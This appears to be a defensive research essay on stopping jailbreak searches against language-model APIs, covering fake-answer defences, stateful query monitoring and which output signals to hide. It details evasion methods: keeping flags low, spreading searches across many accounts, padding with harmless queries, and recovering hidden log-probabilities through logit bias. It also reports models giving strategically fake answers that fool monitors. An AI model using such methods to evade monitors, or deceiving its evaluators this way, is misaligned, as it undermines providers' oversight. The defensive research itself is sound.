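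An attacker could undo much of ProAct's benefit by continuing after an apparent success. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a real jailbreak and the target answers all the others with convincing fakes. An attacker who stops at the first apparent success has a 5% chance of having a real one. Making 50 attempts raises the chance of getting at least one to 92%. If a person needs two minutes to check each reply, checking all 50 takes an hour and 40 minutes.

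Human review won't scale to hundreds of thousands of queries, so it helps most at the end of a search, when only a few candidates remain to verify. The reviewer must also be able to recognise a correct answer. Checking that code runs is much easier than checking instructions for a chemical process, where a mistake might not show until someone tries them.

An attacker can also avoid the false feedback by perfecting prompts on another model first. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to stop such prompts. The same should apply to ProAct when a prompt works the first time, because the target then never refuses.

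### Harmless users who get false answers

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. A nurse who asks which drug combinations are fatal so that she can avoid them may be refused. Normally she would know this and could rephrase the question or look elsewhere. With ProAct, she could instead get a confident reply that seems to contain coded instructions for poisoning someone. She would get no warning that the reply was fake, because ProAct's instructions to the model that writes the fakes rule out phrases that might reveal them as harmless.

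Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct has no effect on usefulness, but they measured this with IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about things like length and format. Models seldom refuse such instructions, so ProAct would hardly ever have acted. The scores with and without it were identical to two decimal places, which shows that it does not affect ordinary requests. A test of the nurse's problem would need to use harmless requests that models tend to refuse, count how many people got a fake response, and record what they did with it. HoneyTrap's test on harmless conversations has the same gap, because it used everyday tasks such as writing and mathematics.

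If a large service gave a fake answer to every query it flagged, even a low error rate would affect many people. With Anthropic's newest classifiers, about 500 of every million ordinary queries would get fake answers, and many of those queries would probably come from people who meant no harm.

D-Judge rewords every reply, so it affects every user. GPT-4's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with larger drops in writing and the humanities. Gong and colleagues point out that a model grades this test, so the rewording may have distorted the scores. On IFEval, the loss was at most one percentage point.

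These tests may miss a more serious problem. The rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and words such as "might", which can matter a great deal in a reply about medicine or law. People who compared a sample of originals and rewordings agreed with the automatic check on 90% of the rewordings it had accepted, so about one in ten didn't contain the same amount of practical information as the original. If an attack gets a harmful answer out of the target, D-Judge passes it on in more direct language.

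At the speed Gong and colleagues report, rewording a 500-token reply also delays it by 2.7 seconds, or about four seconds with the average number of retries.

The online-learning defence doesn't deceive users, but it can make a mistaken refusal more likely to happen again. It treats every refused prompt as harmful, so the nurse's refused question would train the rewriter to get similar questions refused. Kaneko and colleagues limit this by mixing in harmless examples from the original training, and their defence slightly improved a measure of answer quality on everyday questions. That measure doesn't test how the defence affects harmless requests that sound dangerous. Someone could also send such requests deliberately to make the service refuse more of them.

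### The case for and against deceiving attackers

Deceiving an attacker has a practical advantage over refusing, because an attacker who knows that an attempt failed will usually try again. If attackers know that some successes are fake, they also have to check the real ones, so every jailbreak takes more work to use. And someone trying to get weapon instructions has a weak claim to a truthful answer, especially if the false one is harmless.

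Some models already behave this way without a system like ProAct. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless. These answers fooled all the output-only monitors the researchers tested.

The same finding is an argument against deception, because safety testers use such monitors too. If a monitor counts fake answers as jailbreaks, a benchmark will make the model look less safe than it is, and making the fakes less convincing will look like a safety improvement. The researchers could reliably detect the fake answers from the model's internal activity, but outsiders can't see that activity through an API. A provider that used fake answers would therefore need to switch them off for outside testers, or at least label them.

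The honesty objection applies even if the system only deceives real attackers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but it should be open about not helping. A provider could argue that this rule covers the model and that ProAct's fakes come from separate software, but the person reading the response can't see that difference.

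Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* opens with a parent whose small daughter kept asking for raisins. Instead of refusing, the parent told her there were none left, and was later unsure whether this was wrong. A company that invented answers to stop repeated requests would have less excuse, because it would be deceiving strangers whose intentions it had guessed from a few lines of text. Once users know that a service sometimes invents answers, they also have reason to doubt its true answers on sensitive subjects, including ones that could keep them safe.

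A fixed refusal message would withhold feedback without misleading the nurse. It couldn't trick an attacker into stopping early, but it might achieve some of ProAct's other effects, such as those seen with DAGR.

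## Detecting a search from its pattern of queries

ProAct and D-Judge change what an attacker sees. A provider can also leave its replies unchanged and look for signs of a search in its query records, because an attacker who learns from feedback has to send many queries. The one-bit search by Davies and colleagues took 660,000 queries on accounts exempt from bans, and they recommend monitoring batches of queries as well as single exchanges.

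### The trace a search leaves

A single query may look innocent even when a series of queries reveals a jailbreak search. The attacker keeps the best prompt so far and changes a small part of it, so many of the queries are near-duplicates. Most early attempts fail, so the account collects far more flags than an ordinary one. The attacker also keeps only the changes that help, so the prompts drift towards what the filter lets through.

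Near-duplicate queries alone are weak evidence of a search, because a company may send the same template thousands of times a day with a different customer's name in it. The evidence is much stronger when the near-duplicates keep triggering a safety classifier.

Systems that look for such patterns are called *stateful* because they keep a record of earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts: a way to reduce each query to a compact fingerprint, a store of past fingerprints, and a similarity threshold. If a new query's fingerprint is too similar to a stored one, the system rejects the query or bans the account. For text, the fingerprint is usually an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

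A provider can also combine the evidence from an account's flags. Suppose a filter flags one ordinary query in 2,000, as Anthropic's newest classifiers do, and flags half the queries in a search. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the account is running a search by 1,000, and each query that passes halves them. If one account in a million is running a search, three flags and three passes bring the odds to about 125 to 1 in favor of a search.

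This simple calculation overstates the certainty because it treats all honest users alike. If a filter flags one in ten of a virologist's queries, each flag raises the odds only fivefold. A provider therefore needs a higher threshold than the calculation suggests, and milder responses before a ban, such as slowing the account down or having a person review it.

### Detectors for image classifiers

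*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this kind of defence for services that label pictures. The researchers trained a neural network to give a picture and a slightly rotated copy similar fingerprints, and stored the fingerprints of each user's recent queries. The detector measured the average distance from a new picture's fingerprint to the nearest stored ones and reported an attack if that distance was too small.

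They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. If false alarms were independent, a user who sent 1,000 ordinary pictures would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. An automatic ban after the first alarm would remove many honest customers.

Chen and colleagues measured the defence by how many times it detected an attack before the attack succeeded, since the attacker would lose an account with each detection. They suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning someone, because an attacker who is banned immediately can work out which query triggered the detection. They tried to evade their own detector by disguising queries in ways that still let the attacker work out the classifier's answer, and reported that the detector remained effective.

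*Blacklight* (2020) found that this detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. The paper's own detector compared hashes, short codes computed from each image, and reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

Attackers then adapted to the detectors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the size and direction of their steps so that no two queries are similar enough to cross the threshold. It also notes that harmless queries sometimes cross it. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), attacks that alter an image's frequencies have also evaded Blacklight. That paper proposes using another clue, the correlation over time between the answers to successive queries in a search.

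An attacker can evade a similarity test by making queries less alike, but that alone doesn't reduce the number of flags, so a provider that tracks both similarity and flags is harder to evade.

### What studies of language models have found

Few studies have tested stateful detection on language models. Most of these studies concern *decomposition attacks*, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers. These attacks are designed to avoid flags, so they should be harder to detect than a jailbreak search. No published study seems to have measured how many accounts an attacker would lose during a jailbreak search.

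Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried to identify harmful users from the queries sent by a single account. A detector that read only the account's latest queries was easy to defeat, because an attacker could send harmless queries until the suspicious ones were no longer among the latest. The researchers instead kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 from a history of 10 to 400, and had a language model judge them together.

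Each detector's score was how often it ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for users. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 76% to 79%. Harmless filler still drove up false alarms, though it did less damage than before.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares queries across accounts. A small model scores how suspicious each request is, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. The monitoring adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

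The table compares this with a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. The attacks were hacking exercises that one model split among several others. An attack counted as "caught" if the system refused at least one harmful request, even if the attack continued.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
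| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in a real service. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means about 400 mistaken refusals. Attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic, so nearly every refusal would be a mistake unless that rate fell sharply.

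The most relevant result for jailbreak searches came from a two-month exercise in which six people tried to beat the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs and could see the monitor's scores. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt even after changing IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within one conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. The testers also found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could split an attack across several groups, so Brown and colleagues changed the system to check more than one group for each request.

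Drift within a conversation has been a poor signal so far. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harm from turn to turn and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. It caught 12.1% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15.1% of the other conversations, so it was slightly more likely to raise an alarm when there was no successful jailbreak. The paper attributes the poor result to role-play attacks, in which each turn is polite and the harm lies in the story the turns build up together.

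Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request. They trained a small model to give the pieces of one harmful task similar fingerprints even if their wording has little in common. The system intercepted at least one piece of 77% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It reduced a live attack's success rate from about 99% to 9%. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the attack's failed attempts, which the system stored and which made later attempts easier to recognise. Paraphrasing every request raised the success rate only to 16%, and extra attempts hardly helped.

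### When a flag costs more than a query

Most published attacks are designed to minimise the total number of queries. If flags lead to bans, an attacker should instead minimise a weighted total that counts each flagged query as *c* ordinary ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, study this problem for image classifiers.

Suppose 128 versions of a picture run from one that a filter allows to one that it flags, and the attacker wants to find where the verdict changes. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes seven queries, but the filter flags half of them on average. Starting at the allowed end and moving up one version at a time takes far more queries but gets at most one flag. A compromise is to move up 16 versions at a time until the first flag, then go back to the last allowed version and move up one at a time. The table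 gives the average number of queries and flags for each method if the change is equally likely to be anywhere.

| Method | Flagged | Not flagged | Cost if *c* = 1 | Cost if *c* = 10 | Cost if *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 39 | 354 |
| Steps of 16, then of 1 | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 29 | 192 |
| Steps of 1 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 64 | 73 | 163 |

If each flag counts as *c* ordinary queries, each method has the lowest total for one of the three values of *c*. As *c* rises, the attacker does better to stay on the allowed side and send more queries. Salmani and colleagues generalize this by dividing the remaining range in the proportion 1 to *c*. When a flag counts as 1,000 ordinary queries, the total for repeated halving is about 2.5 times the total for their method.

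Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided flags by sending far too many unflagged queries, in some cases about a million for every 100 flagged ones. Salmani and colleagues apply this ratio to the social network X, where an account can post 2,400 times a day, and assume that X suspends an account after ten violations. The 100 flagged queries would get ten accounts suspended, but sending the million unflagged queries in a day would take about 400 accounts. A provider that limits both flags and queries therefore makes attacks harder whether they minimize flags or queries.

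The same trade-off should apply to searches against language models, although this study covers only images. If the attacker chooses queries that the filter blocks 5% of the time instead of half the time, each reply gives 0.29 bits of information instead of 1, so the attacker needs about 3.5 times as many queries to learn the same amount.

### How many accounts a search would need

Suppose a provider suspends an account after 50 flags and flags half of all the queries in a search. Each account then lasts for about 100 queries, and a search of 660,000 queries needs about 6,600 accounts. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

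| Flags before suspension | Half of queries flagged | One in ten flagged | One in 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,000 accounts | 6,600 | 660 |
| 50 | 6,600 accounts | 1,320 | 132 |
| 200 | 1,650 accounts | 330 | 33 |

At the price of UK AISI's search against Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of the 6,600 accounts would send five cents' worth of queries. If the attacker paid $1 per account for a phone number or a payment card, the accounts would cost $6,600, 20 times as much as the queries. Making accounts harder to obtain would then deter the attacker much more than raising the price of a query.

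The attacker could respond by avoiding flags. If the filter flagged only 5% of queries and the search took 3.5 times as many, it would need about 2.3 million queries and 2,300 accounts. At $1 per account, the total would fall from about $6,900 to about $3,500. That is half the price, but still ten times what the search would cost without suspensions. (The estimate assumes that the attacker can find such queries throughout the search, which may not be possible.)

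A slow review would undo most of the benefit. If an account could keep sending one query a second for an hour after its fiftieth flag, it would send about 3,700 queries instead of 100, and the attacker would need only about 180 accounts. The provider can avoid this by pausing the account until someone has reviewed it.

Rate limits alone would mostly slow the attacker down. One account limited to 1,000 queries a day would need 660 days to complete the search, but 660 such accounts could finish it in a day.

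### Spreading a search over many accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can keep each one below the threshold. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask whether any monitor can detect this without knowing which accounts belong together. They split 91 harmful programming tasks into 365 harmless-looking requests and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code.

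One monitor was given perfect information about what each request was for. When it combined the records of all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of innocent requests, because different people had asked for pieces that would be dangerous together. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no innocent requests, but attackers who used a new account for every request always succeeded. Better interpretation of the requests would not have solved the problem, because the monitor had no way to tell which answers would reach the same person.

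Retrying helped the attacker a great deal. In a test set up to favour the defence, attacks against a simple word-based filter succeeded 8.75% of the time when the attacker had one attempt at each piece, and 98.75% of the time with a second attempt. In another experiment, an attacker raised the success rate from 47.2% to 99.4% by learning which styles of request got through, using only whether the service had allowed or blocked each one.

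Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate, which shares two authors with their paper. It stopped no attacks at the settings they chose in advance. At other settings, it refused at most 1% of innocent requests for the same code but blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated ordinary requests. TwinGate had been trained on other kinds of harmful task, which may explain part of the failure.

These results are less discouraging for anyone trying to detect a jailbreak search, because their proof assumes that attack requests look just like ordinary ones. An attacker searching for a way past a safety classifier sends near-duplicates of a forbidden request and gets flagged repeatedly, and few honest users do either. If 6,600 new accounts all send versions of one prompt, a defender may be able to detect them as a group by the similarity of their requests.

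Providers have linked separate pieces of an attack in practice. Brown and colleagues describe a spying campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts involved. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, perhaps like those at banks, to make replacement accounts harder to get. Such checks would also exclude some honest people, including those without the right documents.

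### Honest users who resemble attackers

A business account serving thousands of customers might send a million ordinary queries a day. If the filter flags one in 2,000, the account collects 500 flags a day and reaches the limit of 50 in under two and a half hours. The provider therefore has to look at the share of queries flagged as well as the number. But an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless queries. Adding nine for each query in the search would leave the number of flags unchanged and raise the cost of a $330 search to about $3,300, assuming all queries cost the same.

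An attacker could also search for jailbreaks through a company's chatbot, whose queries all reach the model provider under the company's account. Suppose the provider's filter normally flags 500 of the account's queries a day, and an attacker adds 1,000 more, half of which are flagged. The provider would notice the flags double to 1,000, but it couldn't tell which customer was responsible, and suspending the account would cut off all of them. If the company attached a code to each customer's queries, the provider could block only the attacker, though it would have to trust the company to assign the codes properly.

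Stateful detection also requires the provider to keep records of what people ask. Fingerprints take less space than full text and reveal less, but they aren't anonymous, because they are useful only if they preserve what a query was about. Sun and colleagues found that one 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about six million past requests. A service with 1,000 requests a second would fill that memory in 100 minutes, and an attacker who waited longer than that between queries might escape detection.

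Merging similar records and deleting those that had gone longest without a match reduced the problem. Detection was almost as good when the store could hold a quarter of the traffic, but noticeably worse at 15%. A provider could keep flagged queries longer than the rest, which would affect fewer people than keeping all queries longer and still preserve much of the evidence of a search.

Security researchers produce the same pattern of queries as attackers because they also search for jailbreaks. A tester with one query in ten flagged would reach 50 flags after 500 queries. Providers can exempt testers they know, as UK AISI's accounts were exempt, but someone who stole such an account could search without interruption. It would be safer for providers to keep recording an exempt account's flags and check that they fit the agreed test. Independent researchers without an agreement would still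 risk a ban for looking for weaknesses.

### Searches that never reach the provider

Monitoring can reveal only the queries that reach the service. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that an attacker can prepare an input on another model and send only the finished version, which leaves no sequence of queries to detect. They proposed pairing their detector with a separate defence against such inputs. With language models, an attacker can run the search on an open-weight model without anyone counting flagged queries.

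A prompt developed on a similar model may fail on the real target, as when inputs tuned on GPT-4 failed on two of the six Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their safety classifiers private, so an attacker has no exact copy to practise on. But an attacker who starts with such a prompt may need only a short search on the real service, which might end before the fiftieth flag.

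## What each signal is worth to ordinary users, and the choices for API design

Suspending an account affects one customer, but withholding a signal takes it away from everyone who used it, nearly all of them for harmless purposes. Kaneko and Baldwin describe a trade-off between transparency and risk, and complain that providers currently decide what to hide case by case. Their experiments measure only the attacker's gain, though. The user's loss is harder to measure, and for some signals it may be larger.

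### Log-probabilities

Suppose a company uses a model to label customer complaints as urgent or not urgent. If the API returns the probability of each label, the company can accept the confident labels and have a person review any complaint with a 20% to 80% chance of being urgent. This works best if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the complaints given an 80% chance of being urgent really are urgent. The training that turns a model into an assistant can distort its probabilities, but the company can check them against old complaints and adjust the cut-offs.

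The substitutes are poor. The company could ask the model to state its confidence, but the vision model that Zhang and colleagues tested nearly always gave one of three numbers. It could also request each label ten times and count how often each answer appears. That costs up to ten times as much, and a complaint with a 95% chance of being labeled "urgent" would get that label all ten times in about 60% of cases, so the label would often look certain when it wasn't.

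OpenAI's API used to score text that the caller supplied, so researchers evaluating a model could run a multiple-choice test by comparing the probability of each option. The 2023 restriction took this scoring away from researchers as well as attackers. Developers who used Gemini's log-probabilities to see why it produced one word rather than another can't do so on Google's newer models.

Outside auditors may lose the most. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that screens loan applications treats two names differently. With one name the probability of "approve" is 62%, and with the other it is 58%. Log-probabilities show the gap in two queries. From text alone, the auditor would need about 490 replies to each version for a 90% chance of ranking them correctly, and many more to measure the gap. (An auditor who only wants the average gap over thousands of applications can pool the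 replies and needs far fewer for each.)

Removing log-probabilities can do more lasting damage to audits than to attacks. An attacker can avoid repeated sampling by asking the target model to compare two prompts, because they only need to know which one works better. An auditor measuring bias needs to know the size of the gap, and asking the model how biased it is doesn't replace measuring it.

Logit bias also has legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues mention developers who use it to keep a model's output within set limits, and others who use it to imitate the effect of fine-tuning without training the model.

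### What users and developers need from a refusal

Software needs to detect refusals. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains that every successful response has a field for why the model stopped, separate from any error report. A program that treated a refusal as a temporary fault might resend the request repeatedly and collect flags for its owner. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, checking this field is the simplest way to detect a refusal, and developers who build agents previously had to scan a stream of partial messages. Anthropic also requires developers to remove or change the refused turn before a conversation continues, which their software can do only if it detects the refusal.

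A marker like this gives attackers little new information, since they can usually recognise a refusal from its text. However, Anthropic's marker also reveals that a classifier intervened, so an attacker can attack the classifier and the model separately, as UK AISI did.

People need more information about a refusal than software does. A virologist whose harmless question sets off a biology filter can rephrase it or apply for special access, but only if she knows what the problem was. Anthropic has moved towards providing this information. An earlier version of its API guide warned that the API included no refusal message, so developers would have to write their own. The current version documents a policy category and an explanation for refusals.

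An unofficial summary, Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), lists four refusal categories: cyber, biology, help with building competing models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It notes that harmless work can trigger them. Naming one of four categories reveals at most two bits, and usually much less, because someone who asks about malware can guess which category applied. The explanation could reveal more if it refers to particular words in the request.

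OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, aims to maximise users' freedom as far as is "safe and feasible". This favours explaining refusals but leaves room to withhold reasons. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require companies that build on its API to follow the principles it sets for its own products, so what a customer learns about a refusal may depend on the company that runs the chatbot. Google's API may return category scores or no specific reason, depending on which filter blocked the request.

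### Visible reasoning

Reasoning lets a reader find the step where an answer went wrong, such as a tax calculation that used last year's rate. It also helps people supervise agents. In *Input threats*, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends recording an agent's stated plan next to its actions so that mismatches stand out. OWASP warns that the stated reasoning is also model output and may not reflect the computation behind the answer. A sensible-looking trace is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, though an obvious mistake in it is still worth finding.

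It is unclear how much seeing a model's full reasoning helps attackers. Kaneko and Baldwin's abstract implies that it cuts the number of queries an attack needs by a factor of about thirty, but their results section reports a factor of only about ten for reasoning and log-probabilities together.

A provider could show the reasoning when the model answers and hide it when the model refuses. After a refusal, the user has no answer to check, and the passages most useful to an attacker are presumably those where the model weighs the request against its rules. An attacker would learn nothing new from the missing reasoning, because the refusal is already visible. Users would lose any explanation of the refusal that the reasoning contained, though a short notice could replace some of it. There seems to be no published test of this arrangement.

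### Official guidance

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* advises developers to restrict or obscure log-probabilities and the logit bias, and to provide only the information users need. (It describes both as appearing in API responses, although the caller sends the logit bias.) The entry covers excessive use, in which attackers run up bills, overload a service or copy a model. It cites the paper by Carlini and colleagues on stealing a model's last layer, but doesn't discuss jailbreak searches. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* confirms that unbounded consumption is still on it.

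OWASP's guide to input threats recommends rounding confidence scores, replacing them with broad ranges or removing them, to make it harder for attackers to use them to improve their inputs. OWASP makes an exception for systems whose users need the scores, such as those that support medical decisions, but still advises giving as little detail as the task allows. It also tells providers to test how much protection this gives, because an attacker can still estimate confidence by making small changes to an input and watching whether the output changes.

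MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. In its entry on hiding outputs, MITRE now advises operators of predictive AI, which classifies or scores things instead of writing text, to return only what the application requires. That may mean withholding or rounding confidence scores, logits and rankings. The entry is titled "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" in MITRE's own data, revised on 31 July 2026. CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a copy on the site of a Luxembourg computer security centre, still has the more general title "Passive ML Output Obfuscation".

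A company therefore can't cite the entry as advice to hide its chatbot's log-probabilities. But the safety classifier in front of the chatbot is a predictive system, so the advice does fit the classifier's scores.

### Removing, rounding or trimming a field

Removing log-probabilities hurts honest users the most, and attackers can still use comparisons or a judge. If the provider keeps the logit bias, attackers may also be able to recover the log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. This would preserve some honest uses and stop their attack. A caller could still learn the order of the most likely tokens by banning them one after another, but not how far apart their probabilities were.

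Rounding does less harm to honest users, though its effect on attackers depends on what the provider rounds. In an earlier example, a change to the input raised the chance of an accepting first word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The log-probabilities are −11.5 and −9.2, which round to −12 and −9, so the attacker still sees the improvement. If the API instead rounded probabilities to whole percentages, both would appear as 0%, as would any probability below half a per cent.

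The company that sorts complaints would hardly notice this kind of rounding, and the auditor could still read off 62% and 58%. Researchers who score long texts would lose more, because those texts contain many unlikely words. An attacker whose starting template already made the accepting word fairly likely would lose little. Rounding would hinder attackers most against targets that almost always refuse, where they most need a graded signal. No one seems to have published a test of this.

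Returning only the top few log-probabilities protects less than it appears to. Carlini's team found an attack that works even when an API reports only the most likely token's log-probability and callers can only lower a token's score by 1. Suppose the top token has a probability of 60% and a hidden token has 1%. Lowering the hidden token's score by 1 reduces its weight to 37% of what it was, and the top token rises to about 60.4%. An attacker can calculate the hidden token's probability from the size of that rise. An API that rounded to whole percentages would show 60% both times, so returning fewer values and rounding them work better together than either does alone.

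Carlini and colleagues also consider limiting how many times anyone may use a logit bias on the same prompt, since stealing a layer takes thousands of values for each prompt. The provider would have to pool records from all users, which creates a privacy risk, to stop attackers from spreading the work over many accounts. The limit would do little against a jailbreak search, which changes the prompt at almost every step and may need only one value each time.

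### Restricting a field to some users or some requests

OWASP recommends giving each user only the features their role requires. A provider could follow this by returning full log-probabilities to verified hospitals, researchers and auditors, and rounded ones to new accounts. However, an attacker might steal a verified account. The provider would also have a conflict of interest, because a company that decides who counts as an auditor can refuse the people most likely to criticise it.

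Alternatively, the provider could return log-probabilities to everyone and drop them only when a safety classifier flags the request. Honest users would lose almost nothing, but callers could infer from the missing field that their request had been flagged. This reveals nothing new if the provider also blocks the reply. But if the classifier only records suspicious requests, the missing field would expose verdicts that used to be private. An attacker could then practise staying below the classifier's threshold without ever being refused.

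Leaving the field out of some unflagged replies at random would do little to hide which queries were flagged. If 1% of unflagged replies lost it, the chance of the same unflagged input losing it three times in a row would be one in a million, so an attacker could find out by sending a query three times. It would be safer for the provider to wait until an account had several flags and then, after a random delay, switch the field off for that account for a few days, so that the attacker couldn't tell which query had triggered the change.

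### Uniform refusals, delays and private logs

If every refusal used the same sentence, a judge couldn't rank them, but a nurse with a harmless question about dangerous drug combinations wouldn't learn why she was refused. A longer fixed notice could help her by listing all the restricted subjects and explaining how to report a mistake or apply for access. Because everyone would get the same notice, its text wouldn't reveal anything about a particular request. A provider could also reserve the notice for the most dangerous subjects and keep ordinary explanations for the rest.

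The rest of the response has to be uniform too. An attacker could still tell refusals apart if some came faster than others, or if the API reported how many reasoning tokens each had used. Partial answers are harder, because a streaming service can't take back words it has already sent. To avoid leaking a fragment, the provider must hold each stretch of text until the classifier has checked it, which makes every user wait a little longer.

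Delaying refusals slows a search that sends one query at a time. If a ten-second delay had applied to half of the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's search, the delays would have totaled 38 days. An attacker who could run 100 queries at once would wait only about nine hours, but every wrongly refused user would still wait the full ten seconds.

Batching is harder to get around. If a provider released its verdicts every ten minutes, a search that needed 1,000 rounds of feedback would take about a week, however many queries the attacker sent in each round. A chatbot can't delay its verdicts this way, because an answer immediately shows that the attempt succeeded. Batching could suit a moderation service that checks large archives overnight, but not one that screens live messages.

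A provider can also log details that it leaves out of the public response. OWASP recommends recording which detection signals a request triggered and what the filters did in response. The refusal notice could include a random reference number. A user who was wrongly refused could give that number to support staff, who could then look up the category and score. An attacker could appeal too, but the staff's response time would limit how quickly they got answers. The logs would contain sensitive information, so the provider would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

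MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* describes how attackers look for scores that a system doesn't need to reveal and that its designers didn't mean users to see. In one case from MITRE's catalogue, researchers found that Proofpoint's email filter left its model's scores in message headers, and they collected the scores by sending many emails through the system.

Providers can still use log-probabilities and classifier scores that they compute but don't return to users to watch for attacks. OWASP notes that a search for an evasive input often appears as a series of small changes with generally rising confidence, and a provider can look for that rise in the hidden scores.

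### The options for each signal

An asterisk marks a cell that rests on inference and not on a measurement or official documentation.

| Signal | Benefit to users | Measured benefit to attackers | How easily attackers can reconstruct it | Least costly restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Confidence thresholds, evaluation, audits* | About ten times fewer queries in Kaneko and Baldwin; little or no gain over text comparisons on prompt injection, usually a large one on images | One comparison gives the order; 3.7 to 10 queries give a value if the API accepts a logit bias | Whole percentages for most users, full values for verified ones* |
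| Logit bias (a setting) | Keeps output within set limits | Recovers hidden log-probabilities | Prompts can imitate it only roughly* | A list of banned tokens, as Carlini and colleagues suggest |
| Visible reasoning | Shows where an answer or an agent's plan went wrong | From about 1,000 queries to a few dozen, in a test that also changed how some targets behaved | Researchers have recovered hidden traces, but their value in a jailbreak search is unknown | Hide it when the model refuses* |
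| Refusal wording | Shows users what to change* | No controlled measurement | Hard to recover from a fixed notice* | A fixed notice for the most dangerous subjects* |
| Refusal category | Helps users and developers choose what to do next* | No measurement | Often obvious from the request* | Keep it in private logs for the most dangerous subjects* |
| Stop reason | Lets software detect refusals | Flags alone were enough for UK AISI's search | Usually clear from the text* | Leave it in place* |
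| Partial answer | Users keep the text they have received* | No comparison of different lengths | Hard if the provider never sends it* | Check text before sending it* |
| Filter scores | Developers can set their own thresholds* | No comparison of the same search with and without them | Slowly, from many flags* | Return only the flag* |
| Attacker's own judge score | None | 88% success, against 64% for random choices, on one small model | The attacker already has it | Fixed refusals, which leave the judge less to grade* |

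The stop reason is the easiest signal to justify returning, because developers depend on it and attackers can mostly do without it. Filter scores help attackers more than they help most developers. A few developers may want them, for example to set a stricter limit in an app for children, but the provider could offer two or three preset levels instead.

### False confidence or extra time

Critics call hidden outputs security through obscurity. Cipher designers try to make a system that stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Hiding log-probabilities doesn't make a model better at refusing, so a prompt that jailbreaks it when they are visible will still work when they are hidden. OWASP compares hidden confidence scores to *gradient masking*, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without correcting the model's mistakes, and warns that hiding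 scores is fragile as a provider's only defence.

If a company's testers see only what the public sees, they may miss a jailbreak because they chose a poor search method, and the company may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. An attacker who knows how to use comparisons may need only a few dozen queries to find one. Carlini and colleagues doubt that providers can hide this information completely in the long run, partly because attackers can infer it and partly because customers want it.

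Hiding outputs can be useful even if it slows attacks without preventing them. OWASP makes this argument about rate limits. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week at one a minute. This gives the provider time to notice, and OWASP considers that the delay may reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Withholding a signal can have the same effect by increasing the number of interactions an attack needs.

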